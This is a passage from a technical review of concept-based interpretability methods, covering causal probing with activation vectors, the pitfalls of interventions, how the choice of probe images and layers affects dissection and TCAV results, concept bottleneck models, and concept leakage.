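Recent models that take both images and text allow a test in the opposite direction. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in activations across 100 pairs of images with and without a concept to get a vector much like Pahde and colleagues' pattern. They added this vector to the activations of six models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families on other inputs and checked whether each model then named the concept.

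At the best layer, the average success rate was 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. For objects, success was concentrated in a few layers, so someone testing only one layer could easily miss it. Deng and colleagues think the low rate for abstract concepts is a sign that the models spread them over many layers. It could also mean that 100 image pairs don't define "justice" well.

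Success here means that a vector can make the model name a concept, but the model might still not rely on that direction when it processes an ordinary picture. Subtracting the vector is closer to a test of reliance. This suppressed mentions of the concept, but the model's internal activations for the concept surged, apparently to compensate. The paper also reports detection without use in geometry problems, where the models recognised the relations that added lines create in a diagram but did not use them to solve the problem.

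### Can interventions mislead as well?

Ablation, erasure and added vectors produce activations that may never occur on real inputs, so the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. They call the shift harmless if the later layers don't respond to it, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally dormant.

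Setting a unit to zero can produce activations that never occur in natural pictures, which may be harmless or misleading. Suppose a hoof unit *z*₁ and a stripe unit *z*₂ have equal activations in all natural pictures, and an experimenter sets the stripe unit to zero in a picture of a zebra, changing the activations from (1, 1) to (1, 0). If the class score is *z*₁, it stays the same. But suppose the score is *z*₁ + 5 × max(0, *z*₁ − *z*₂ − 0.5). The added term is zero when the activations are equal, so the two networks give the same scores on all natural pictures. At (1, 0) the term is 2.5, and the score rises from 1 to 3.5. The experimenter would conclude that stripes strongly reduce the score, although they have no such effect in natural pictures.

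How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies interventions that produce the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Its tests include models with such a pathway planted in them. The usual safeguard is to measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones. On one task, this measure did worse than chance at identifying the successes that used the planted pathway. The paper's own test does much better when the pathway drives single units outside their normal range.

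In unmodified versions of the older language models GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such abnormal activity. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one method on a task that required matching verbs to their subjects. That method searches for the direction that produces the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* calls these cases candidates, so they may not all be errors. Still, an intervention that works in one model needs checking again in another, especially if the researchers searched for the direction that would make it work.

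Some of the experiments on concepts are more exposed to this problem than others. A single unit in a classifier like Bau and colleagues' is often zero, but 492 units are rarely all zero at once. Their church pictures stayed realistic after the tree units were turned off, which is some reassurance. Elazar and colleagues' random deletions control for general damage, but not for a dormant pathway that would activate only when the property's own directions are deleted.

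Editing the input avoids the problem to the extent that the edited input looks natural. The rewritten restaurant reviews are ordinary text, but a bathroom photograph with an object pasted into it looks less natural. Changing only one concept is still difficult. For example, Goyal and colleagues explain that testing whether a "doctor" classifier depends on the doctor being male would require the same photograph with a woman in the same clothes and position.

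## How far do the explanations depend on the labelled images and concepts supplied?

Dissecting a unit or fitting a CAV requires labelled images, and two careful people may choose different ones. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much this choice matters. They explained the same ResNet18, trained on Places365, once with the 19,733 ADE20K images and once with the 10,103 Pascal images. Both sets are part of Broden.

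### One network, two sets of images

The simplest explanations came from a regression that predicts the network's answer from the human concept labels for each image. The leading concepts for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also a leading concept for "corn field", which may be because 12.0% of Pascal's images contain a dog, against 0.5% of ADE20K's. The datasets' bedroom pictures also differ. Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

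Dissection gave different answers too. In the layer before the classifier, 123 units passed the 0.04 threshold with both collections. These are five of them:

| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | plant | 0.068 | potted plant | 0.140 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 172 | car | 0.055 | bus | 0.101 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
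| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their main text that 60 of the 123 units received two very different labels, but their appendix, which lists every unit, puts the number at 69. They checked whether these units were polysemantic, in which case both labels could be right. Only 7 of the 69 passed the threshold for both labels on the same images, so the researchers ruled out polysemanticity as the explanation.

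In 18 of the 69 cases where the labels differ, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train". ADE20K's words for these are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", which is probably why the appendix gives the Pascal word an IoU of exactly 0 on ADE20K in all 18 cases. Rarity can also lower a score, since a concept much smaller than a unit's mask can't reach a high IoU, and a good horse detector may fail on a collection with very few horses. Some of the 69 units may therefore respond to two things, or to one thing with two names. Still, an analyst who had only ADE20K would have called unit 257 a tent detector, with a score just over the threshold, and would have had no reason to suspect that it also responds to buses.

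For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20K and Pascal, once on each dataset. The classifiers worked well, with an average area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking a picture with the concept above one without it) of 92.0% for ADE20K and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Going by the 32 values in the table, their cosine similarity had a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078, though the main text gives 0.078 as the average. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the agreement is only slightly better than chance.

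Two accurate classifiers can disagree this much if a layer holds the same information in several places. Suppose units A and B both respond to lamps. In one image collection, A also responds to ceilings, so the classifier trained on it relies on B. In the other, B also responds to windows, so the classifier relies on A. Both classifiers detect lamps, but the cosine between their directions is 0. If the bedroom score rises with A and falls with B, one CAV gives a positive sensitivity and the other a negative one. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but didn't compute TCAV scores, so their study doesn't show how often the TCAV result for a class would change.

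Rane and colleagues found that the choice of auditing images can change the conclusion about what a classifier relies on. They tested a skin cancer classifier for reliance on a timestamp, which none of its training images had. The auditing sets differed in how often the timestamp appeared together with another artefact that the classifier did rely on. The timestamp's importance, measured with ordinary CAVs, varied between 0.5% and 11% across neighbouring sets, although the classifier stayed the same.

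### How well do the images suit the network?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data and offer a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the network's last layer and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the network's original answers. Because the retrained layer can use all the network's features, they treat its accuracy as an upper bound on what a concept-based explanation fitted to those images could achieve. The retrained layer matched the original answers on 63.7% of the Pascal images and 75.7% of the ADE20K images. For a concept bottleneck model probed with test images of the bird species it was trained on, the figure was 89.3%.

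The shortfall may not come only from a difference in the kind of picture. If training used the usual 60% of each collection, Pascal supplied only about 6,000 images for 365 classes. The test is still easy to run and useful, because it shows that an explanation built on Pascal can't be trusted to describe what the network does on the other third of even Pascal's own pictures.

### Can a class rest on concepts that are harder to learn?

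Explaining that a network recognises a bathroom by its bathtub suggests that the network can recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a concept should therefore be easier to learn than the class it explains, and that methods should drop concepts that fail this test.

They measured learnability by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet's objects. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every true example above all the others. Average precision drops when true examples are rare, so they rescaled it as if every concept and every class made up one image in 365, or one in 200 for birds.

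| Task | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes and bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

They then examined the five most important concepts for each of ten random scene classes, according to a method that splits a class prediction into a weighted sum of concept directions. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself, and by their published figures 36 of the 50 concepts were. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". Other concepts were easier to learn than their class, such as "roller coaster" (73.0%) and "hot tub" (59.1%) for "water park" (38.3%).

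A classifier with a low figure can still be useful. Suppose it detects 80% of the pictures with a lamp and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. If one picture in 365 has a lamp, then 365 pictures produce on average 0.8 correct detections and about 18 false alarms, so only 4% of its detections are right.

The yardstick also favours the classes. Their figures come from networks trained for exactly that task, while the concept classifiers had to make do with borrowed features and sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. For scenes, using features from a Places365 network made no significant difference, which answers part of this objection. For birds the comparison looks more lopsided. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, which learned the bird attributes directly, got only about 3% of the attribute values wrong. (An error rate and an average precision measure different things,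 so the two results don't contradict each other.)

Even with a fair measure of learnability, a class can be easier to recognise than any of the signs it rests on, because a network can combine them. If five independent signs are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of the five is right about 84% of the time. A network could recognise bathrooms from weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a countertop without being good at detecting any of them. So concepts don't strictly have to be learnable for an explanation to be correct, contrary to what Ramaswamy and colleagues claim.

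The finding is still a good reason for suspicion, because if a classifier barely detects screen doors, the direction it learned may represent something else found in bathrooms, such as tiles. An analyst should report how well each concept classifier works, and treat an important concept with a poor classifier as a possibility to investigate.

### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to use concept-based explanations. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph. The page added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four candidate scenes, and the participant guessed which scene the network had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking every concept correctly would give the network's choice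 the highest score.

| Explanation | Participants | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | 25 | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The figures for predicting the network's answer were calculated by taking the highest-scoring answer given each participant's ticks. Guessing would give 25%. The advantage over example images is too small to mean much, because the groups were small and individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

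Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, based mainly on what participants said they preferred. Participants saw explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, along with how often each size matched the network. 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. They did the prediction task about as well with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody did it with more than 32. Participants had little background in machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

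The limit applies to what a person has to read, and dissection can search 1,197 concepts while printing only one label per unit. But a long dictionary can also increase statistical error. In Rane and colleagues' simulations, the error of the seven methods compared with ICON rose to between 0.40 and 0.85 as the list grew from 5 to 100 concepts, while ICON's stayed at about 0.20.

### The layer and the position in the picture

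An analyst who uses TCAV also has to pick a layer. Nicolson and colleagues studied whether the CAVs for one concept in two layers can have the same effect. Let *f* turn the activations *a*₁ of an earlier layer into the activations *a*₂ of a later one. The CAVs *v*₁ and *v*₂ are consistent if, for every input,

*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *a*₂ + *v*₂

Nicolson et al. (2024) call concept activation vectors (CAVs) *v*₁ and *v*₂ from two layers consistent if adding *v*₁ to the earlier layer's activations always changes the later layer's activations by *v*₂. They prove that this requires *f*, the function from the earlier layer's activations to the later layer's, to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats after a step of *v*₁, which is an unlikely form for a network's layers to take. In a ResNet-50, CAVs for "striped" from two layers were closer to consistent than random directions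 were, but even a later-layer vector optimised to agree with the earlier CAV left an error.

TCAV scores from different layers sometimes contradict each other. For the classes "tiger" and "leopard", the scores showed a positive influence of "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet-50 but suggested no sensitivity to it in earlier layers. Yet the CAVs separated striped images with over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept.

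One measure of how far layers agree about a concept is |2*q* − 1|, where *q* is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score lies above the score of random CAVs. It is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.868 for 6 classes and 16 concepts in a ResNet-50, and 0.841 for networks trained on Elements, a collection of computer-drawn shapes. But 14% and 23% of the values, respectively, were 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. An analyst who tests only one layer has a real chance of picking one that contradicts the others.

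Elements also let Nicolson and colleagues control which concepts occur together. In one version, only triangles could be red. A network trained on it had to recognise striped triangles, and TCAV gave high scores to "striped", "triangle" and "red". Colour was irrelevant to the class, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar because the two concepts occurred together in the training data. When all colours and shapes combined freely in the training images, "red" no longer had a high score. CAVs for colours that exclude each other often pointed in opposing directions, so the vector for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green".

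A CAV fitted to a whole convolutional layer has separate weights for each position in the image, so it depends on where the concept appears in the example images. When the examples showed stripes only on the left, the CAV had large weights on the left and almost none on the right. This CAV got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles on the left", while CAVs for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones. Nicolson and colleagues show the effect by computing the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each position and drawing the results as a map. An unexpected bright patch in the map means that the example images should be flipped or replaced.

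### What the counterexamples contribute

A CAV depends as much on the images without the concept as on the images with it. For a CAV computed as a difference of averages, *Concept activation vectors* gives the expected value as μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation for the concept and μ₀ is the average for the counterexamples. Any change in μ₀ therefore moves the expected vector by the same amount.

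Suppose a layer has one unit for visible blood vessels in a skin lesion and one for how regular they are. Lesions with regular vessels average (1, 0.3), those with irregular vessels (1, −0.3), and those without visible vessels (0, 0). If the counterexamples are lesions without visible vessels, the CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" are (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). Their cosine is 0.83 because both mostly represent the presence of vessels. If the counterexamples are a mixture of lesions with vessels, averaging (1, 0), the CAVs are (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3), which point in opposite directions, as the names suggest.

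Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of counterexamples affected the CAVs for a melanoma classifier. With random images as counterexamples, the linear classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. For example, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for "irregular vascular structures", and zero or less with all the others.

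The TCAV scores did not reveal this. With either set of counterexamples, most scores agreed across layers, and they linked irregular structures to cancer, as a doctor would expect. An analyst who looked only at the scores could plausibly have concluded that the network reasons like a dermatologist. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful scores.

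### Repeated runs and tampering

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed supply of random images among several runs, because averaging over runs steadies a TCAV score more reliably than adding random images to a single run. Someone who needs the vector itself, for example to remove a bias from a network, should put as many images as possible into each run and use a difference of averages. Their experiments cover images, tables, text and models that combine images and text, but they warn that the number of images needed must be worked out separately for each network and layer.

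Repeating TCAV with new random images doesn't measure the error that comes from the choice of concept images. For a concept vector computed as a difference of averages, *Concept activation vectors* gives the covariance as Σ₁/*n*₁ + Σ₀/*n*₀, where Σ₁ and Σ₀ describe the spread of the concept and random groups and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of images in them. Adding random images shrinks only the second term. If every run uses the same 30 concept images, the first term stays the same, and the spread between runs doesn't reflect it unless the concept images are redrawn too.

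The images can also be attacked. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) shows that small alterations to the concept images can change TCAV's result, so the images need the same protection as the network. This is a reason for auditors to collect the images themselves, or at least to keep control of them.

### What to state alongside a result

A reader can judge a concept-based explanation only if the analyst states the choices behind it:

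- The source of the images, how many there are for each concept, and how often the concept occurs in them. A retrained last layer gives a rough figure for how well the images suit the network.
- The counterexamples, and a table of similarities between the CAVs. Opposites that come out as near neighbours are a sign that the vectors don't mean what their names say.
- Every concept tried, including those that scored nothing, and how well each concept's classifier worked on new images.
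- The results for all the layers tried, with the number of runs, the average and the spread. For convolutional layers, a map of the CAV's weights by position belongs here too.
- At least one control with a known answer, such as a concept that the network can't have learned because its training images never contained it.

Most of this takes little computing. Ramaswamy and colleagues needed less than two minutes on an ordinary processor for each of their linear models. Collecting a second set of labelled images takes much more work, and the same researchers note that few suitable sets exist. If a second set exists and gives a different explanation, the analyst should publish both explanations.

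## How does a concept bottleneck model build the dictionary into the network?

Dissection and TCAV search a finished network for the listed concepts, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has to learn them during training.

### From image to concepts to label

A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor *h* turns an image *x* into *k* numbers, *ĉ* = *h*(*x*), one for each listed concept. The label predictor *g* turns those numbers into a label, *ŷ* = *g*(*ĉ*). Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to *k* units and read *ĉ* from it. People supply concept labels only for training, and the model predicts the concepts for new images.

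Since *ŷ* = *g*(*h*(*x*)), the image can affect the label only through the predicted concept values *ĉ*. Two images with the same concept values get the same label, however different they look. A radiologist can therefore check whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without a narrowed joint space by changing that one value and recomputing the label. The result describes the model and may not hold for the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which can predict arthritis well without causing it. Editing the swelling value changes the predicted grade, but causing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis.

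Predicting through concepts is older than CBMs. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes that animals share to recognise classes without training images. Others did something similar for faces that year. Networks trained directly from image to label soon outperformed these systems, which left the impression that predicting through concepts lowers accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested whether it still does.

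### Three ways to train the two parts

The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels *c*, added up over all *k* concepts. The label loss does the same for the final label *y*. Koh and colleagues combine the two in three ways:

| Scheme | What *h* minimises | What *g* minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | concept loss of *h*(*x*) | label loss of *g*(*c*), using the true concepts |
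| Sequential | concept loss of *h*(*x*) | label loss of *g*(*h*(*x*)), with *h* already trained |
| Joint | label loss of *g*(*h*(*x*)) + λ × concept loss of *h*(*x*) | the same sum, at the same time |

Suppose *h* often misses hooked beaks in small photographs. An independent label predictor is trained only on correct beak labels, so it gives the beak value too much weight. A sequential one is trained on *h*'s outputs, including the mistakes, and can learn to rely on the beak less. In a joint model, training can also change what *h*'s "hooked beak" neuron responds to if that improves label prediction.

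The weight λ controls the joint model's tradeoff between concept accuracy and label accuracy. As λ approaches 0, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows, the model approaches the sequential one. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best label accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds.

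### Accuracy on birds and knees

The bird task has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. The knee task has 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 patients. The model predicts ten signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The error measure for the knee task is root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance from the right grade.

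| Model | Bird species wrong | Knee grade RMSE | Bird concepts wrong | Knee concept RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 | 3.4% | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 | 3.4% | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 | 3.1% | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 | 9.3% (linear probe) | 0.680 (linear probe) |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee task. On the bird task, it raised error by 2.4 percentage points for the joint model and by more than 6 for the other two. The most accurate bird model, with 16.2% error, predicted the concepts as a side task. The concept labels helped that network, but editing its concept values does not change the species it predicts.

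The knee result has a plausible explanation. Koh and colleagues analyse a simple case in which all the relationships are linear. With *k* concepts, *d* input variables, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label, they show that with many training examples

excess error of the independent CBM / excess error of the standard model ≤ ((*k*/*d*) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where excess error is the part that better training could remove. With 10 concepts, 100 inputs, and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, the ratio is at most 0.2/1.1 = 0.18. A few clean concepts therefore save training data. On knees, the sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the data as the standard network did with all of it, but the bird task showed no such gain.

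Koh and colleagues also tested whether a CBM relies less on the background than a standard network does. They cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own kind of scene, such as a forest path, and then shuffled the pairings for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the CBMs in 48.2% to 49.6%. Several species share each concept, so during training a concept appears against several backgrounds and doesn't reliably predict any one of them. The CBMs still made more than twice as many mistakes as on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues warn that CBMs might not help with a different set of concepts or a different kind of change.

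### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues tested concept intervention by simulating an expert who corrected the model's concepts using the dataset's labels. For knee grading, they first used separate data to find which concepts improved the predicted grade most when corrected, then corrected concepts in that order. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Correcting a concept for birds takes an extra step, because *g* receives raw scores in the sequential and joint models. The sigmoid function converts these scores to probabilities, so a 1 for "present" would mean a probability of only 73%, and a 0 for "absent" would mean 50%. Koh and colleagues instead write in the 95th percentile of the concept's raw scores in training if the concept is present, and the 5th percentile if it is absent. Suppose these are 4 and −6 for "black wing", and the model gives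 a crow in shadow a score of −1.2, a probability of 23%. The correction raises the score to 4, a probability of 98%. If the label predictor gives black wings a weight of 0.9 for "crow", the crow's score rises by 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.7.

Koh and colleagues call the percentile rule ad hoc, and it probably works worst for rare concepts. Their list includes attributes found in as few as 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. For an attribute that rare, the 95th percentile falls at the border between birds with the attribute and birds without it, so "present" may be a weak signal. When they connected *g* to the probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

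They corrected bird concepts in groups, since a person who names the wing colour answers every yes-or-no question about it at once. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they chose the groups at random. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) choose the next question separately for each image. They score each concept by adding the model's uncertainty about it to how much knowing it would be likely to change the label, then subtracting the cost of asking. A concept with a predicted probability of 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and one at 99% has only 0.08 bits. For a bird with closed wings, the method asked about wing shape, which nobody could infer from the picture. The abstract reports a gain of 5 to 10% after five questions, but the results section reports 20 to 25% over any fixed order, so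 the size of the gain is uncertain.

Corrections don't help every model. The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any correction, but it did best once all ten knee concepts had been replaced, because its label predictor was trained on true concept values. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate when corrected. Its neurons no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so its label predictor had not learned to use the true values. Corrections were also less effective when a linear label predictor replaced the three-layer one, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

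### Do people make useful corrections?

The simulated expert never makes a mistake and always answers. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested real people. In two studies with 705 participants, each person classified ten items. Some people judged whether emails were fraudulent or legitimate, and others judged which of two sparrow species a bird belonged to. Some worked alone, some saw the model's label, some also saw six concepts, and some could change those concepts. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

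On the emails, people working alone got 76% right, people who saw only the model's label got 81%, and people who also saw its concepts got 83%, whether or not they could change them. The three groups with help did not differ significantly. Seeing the concepts helped when the model was wrong. People who could see but not change them got 68% of those emails right, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs improve on a label alone only if the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people interact with the model. The last condition is hard to interpret, since people who bother to change concepts may be more careful anyway. Participants mostly changed concepts that the model had got wrong, as Koh and colleagues imagined.

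### One set of concept labels per species

The bird results depend on how Koh and colleagues processed the labels. A single crowdworker had annotated each photograph, and the annotations were noisy, so the team took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) confirms that this raises performance but warns that it can harm fairness. For example, if a species has red males and brown females, and most of its photographs show males, every female would be labelled red.

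The vote also ties the concept labels to the species, so a model that recognises the species can predict all its attributes without detecting any of them in the picture. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species labels agree with the crowdworkers' original labels on only about 82% of image and concept pairs, and on 84% where the crowdworkers were most certain. Koh and colleagues' models matched the species labels on about 97% of values. Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy that high requires predicting attributes typical of the species even when they aren't visible. That is probably right for many photographs, but some of the disagreement must come from careless crowdworkers, so a model that predicts only visible attributes could exceed 82%.

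Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species from each photograph's original attribute labels alone. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with about 80% for Koh and colleagues' joint model. Some of the gap arises because an image model can detect degrees of colour and shape that yes-or-no labels leave out. Saralajew and colleagues also built models that compute each concept value from one small patch of the image. When trained on the species labels, these models used the bird's head as evidence for attributes of the body, wings and tail.

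The vote also makes the simulated corrections look better. Each corrected value is the one assigned to the bird's species, so it gives the model information about the correct species. Koh and colleagues replaced values only for visible parts of the bird, but they say the results are still optimistic.

The knee labels belong to individual x-rays, but they also depend partly on the grade. Radiologists assessed most of the signs only in patients who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. Radiologists also use these signs to decide the grade, so knee x-rays are close to the best case for a concept list.

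### How much do absent concepts contribute?

Readers of a CBM's explanation usually look at the concepts it found in the picture. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the output those concepts account for. For each test photograph, they set the predicted probability of one concept at a time to 0, recorded how far the output moved, and calculated each concept's share of the total movement. In a bird CBM with 97.7% concept accuracy, concepts labelled present accounted for 41.6% of the movement and those labelled absent for 58.4%.

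On average, only about 7 of the 112 concepts are present in a test photograph, so each present concept accounts for about 6% of the movement and each absent one for about 0.6%. A model that always predicted "absent" would therefore be right about 94% of the time, which makes the 97.7% accuracy less impressive than it sounds.

The 58.4% must come from absent concepts to which the model gave a probability above 0, because setting a probability to 0 changes nothing if it is already 0. The result therefore can't be explained by absence being good evidence, as when a missing red breast makes a robin unlikely. Some of the nonzero probabilities are mistakes. An accuracy of 97.7% means about 2.6 wrong values per photograph, and a concept wrongly predicted as present can move the output a lot. The rest of the 58.4% comes from small probabilities that a person reading the explanation would round down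 to "no".

The exact share may not carry over to other CBMs, because the underlying network had been fine-tuned on about 80% of the test photographs. In the same test, Rountree and colleagues' own architecture, in which a concept set to zero contributes nothing directly to the output, got 91.3% of its effect from present concepts.

### What the list leaves out

The main extra work in building a CBM is labelling every training image with every concept. Koh and colleagues point out that labelling may take little extra effort when a doctor has to look at the x-ray anyway, and that the labels can reduce the number of x-rays needed. Other researchers have since had language models write the list of concepts, which saves some of this work.

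Koh and colleagues also shortened the list by dropping rare concepts, which had too few examples for the models to learn. This left 112 of the 312 attributes in the bird dataset and 10 of the 18 signs in the knee dataset. Cysts were among the dropped signs, so a radiologist who notices one has no cyst value to correct in the model.

If the list lacks a concept that the task needs, correcting the other concepts may not make up for it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this on a synthetic task about robots, where none of the concept-based models outperformed an ordinary network, even with perfect corrections. Koh and colleagues suggested adding a direct connection from the image to the label, but then the image can affect the label without passing through the concepts, and correcting a concept no longer determines how the model interprets it. Without such a connection, a joint model can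 still lower its label loss by encoding unlisted information in the concept values, which researchers call concept leakage.

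## What is concept leakage, and how is it measured?

Concept leakage occurs when a model's predicted concept values contain information beyond the concepts themselves that the label predictor can use. It arises because most concept bottleneck models give the label predictor a probability or raw score for each concept, not just a yes or no. Two images that both clearly lack a concept can therefore get different numbers. The label predictor can use that difference, even though a person reading the explanation rounds both numbers to "no".

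### An example with one concept

Suppose a CBM has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its only concept is "the digit is a 3", and the ten digits are equally common. If the label predictor receives a correct binary label for that concept, the best it can do is answer "odd" for every 3 and "even" for everything else. It is right about the 3s and the five even digits, which make up 60% of the images.

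If the concept predictor outputs 0.98 for 3s, 0.02 for even digits and 0.05 for the other odd digits, every concept value is correct after rounding. But the label predictor can still classify every digit correctly by answering "even" below 0.035 and "odd" above it. The explanation for a 7 would be that the digit is not a 3, which is true but has almost nothing to do with why the model called it odd.

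Information theory gives the size of the leak. The label *y* has an entropy *H*(*y*) of 1 bit, because odd and even are equally likely. Knowing the true concept value *c* removes all uncertainty about the 3s. It leaves 0.99 bits for the other nine tenths of the images, since four of the nine remaining digits are odd. The uncertainty that remains is *H*(*y* | *c*) = 0.89 bits, so the concept itself carries only 0.11 bits about the label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the predicted values *ĉ* add for someone who already knows *c*:

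*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

In the digit example *ĉ* leaves no uncertainty at all, so the leakage is 0.89 − 0 = 0.89 bits.

### Why the extra information gets in

Joint training rewards leakage directly, because it minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. The usual concept loss for an absent concept is −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability. Raising *p* from 0.02 to 0.05 adds 0.031 to the concept loss for an image. This increase applies to four digits in ten, so the average concept loss rises by 0.012. The label loss, meanwhile, can fall from 0.62 (0.89 bits in natural-logarithm units) to almost nothing. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss for any λ below about 50, and a gap between the two probabilities narrower than 0.03 would raise the concept loss even less. Koh and colleagues used far lower values of λ.

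Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that leakage falls as λ grows but does not reach zero. At values above about 10, their models often learned the label badly. Raising λ also reduced leakage less in models that pass raw scores to the label predictor. This may be because raw scores magnify small differences between probabilities. In the digit example, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 correspond to raw scores of −3.9 and −2.9, so a gap of 0.03 becomes a gap of about 1, which a label predictor can exploit with much smaller weights.

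Sequential training doesn't reward leakage, because the concept predictor is fully trained before the label is used. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage still occurs. A concept's predicted probability depends on how far the input is from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it retains some information about the input's position.

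Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate this with four clusters of points in a plane. The concept is present in the upper two clusters and absent in the lower two. If the concept's raw score is simply a point's height, the cluster centres get these probabilities:

| Cluster centre | Concept | Label | Predicted probability |
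|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | absent | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | absent | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | present | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | present | 1 | 0.88 |

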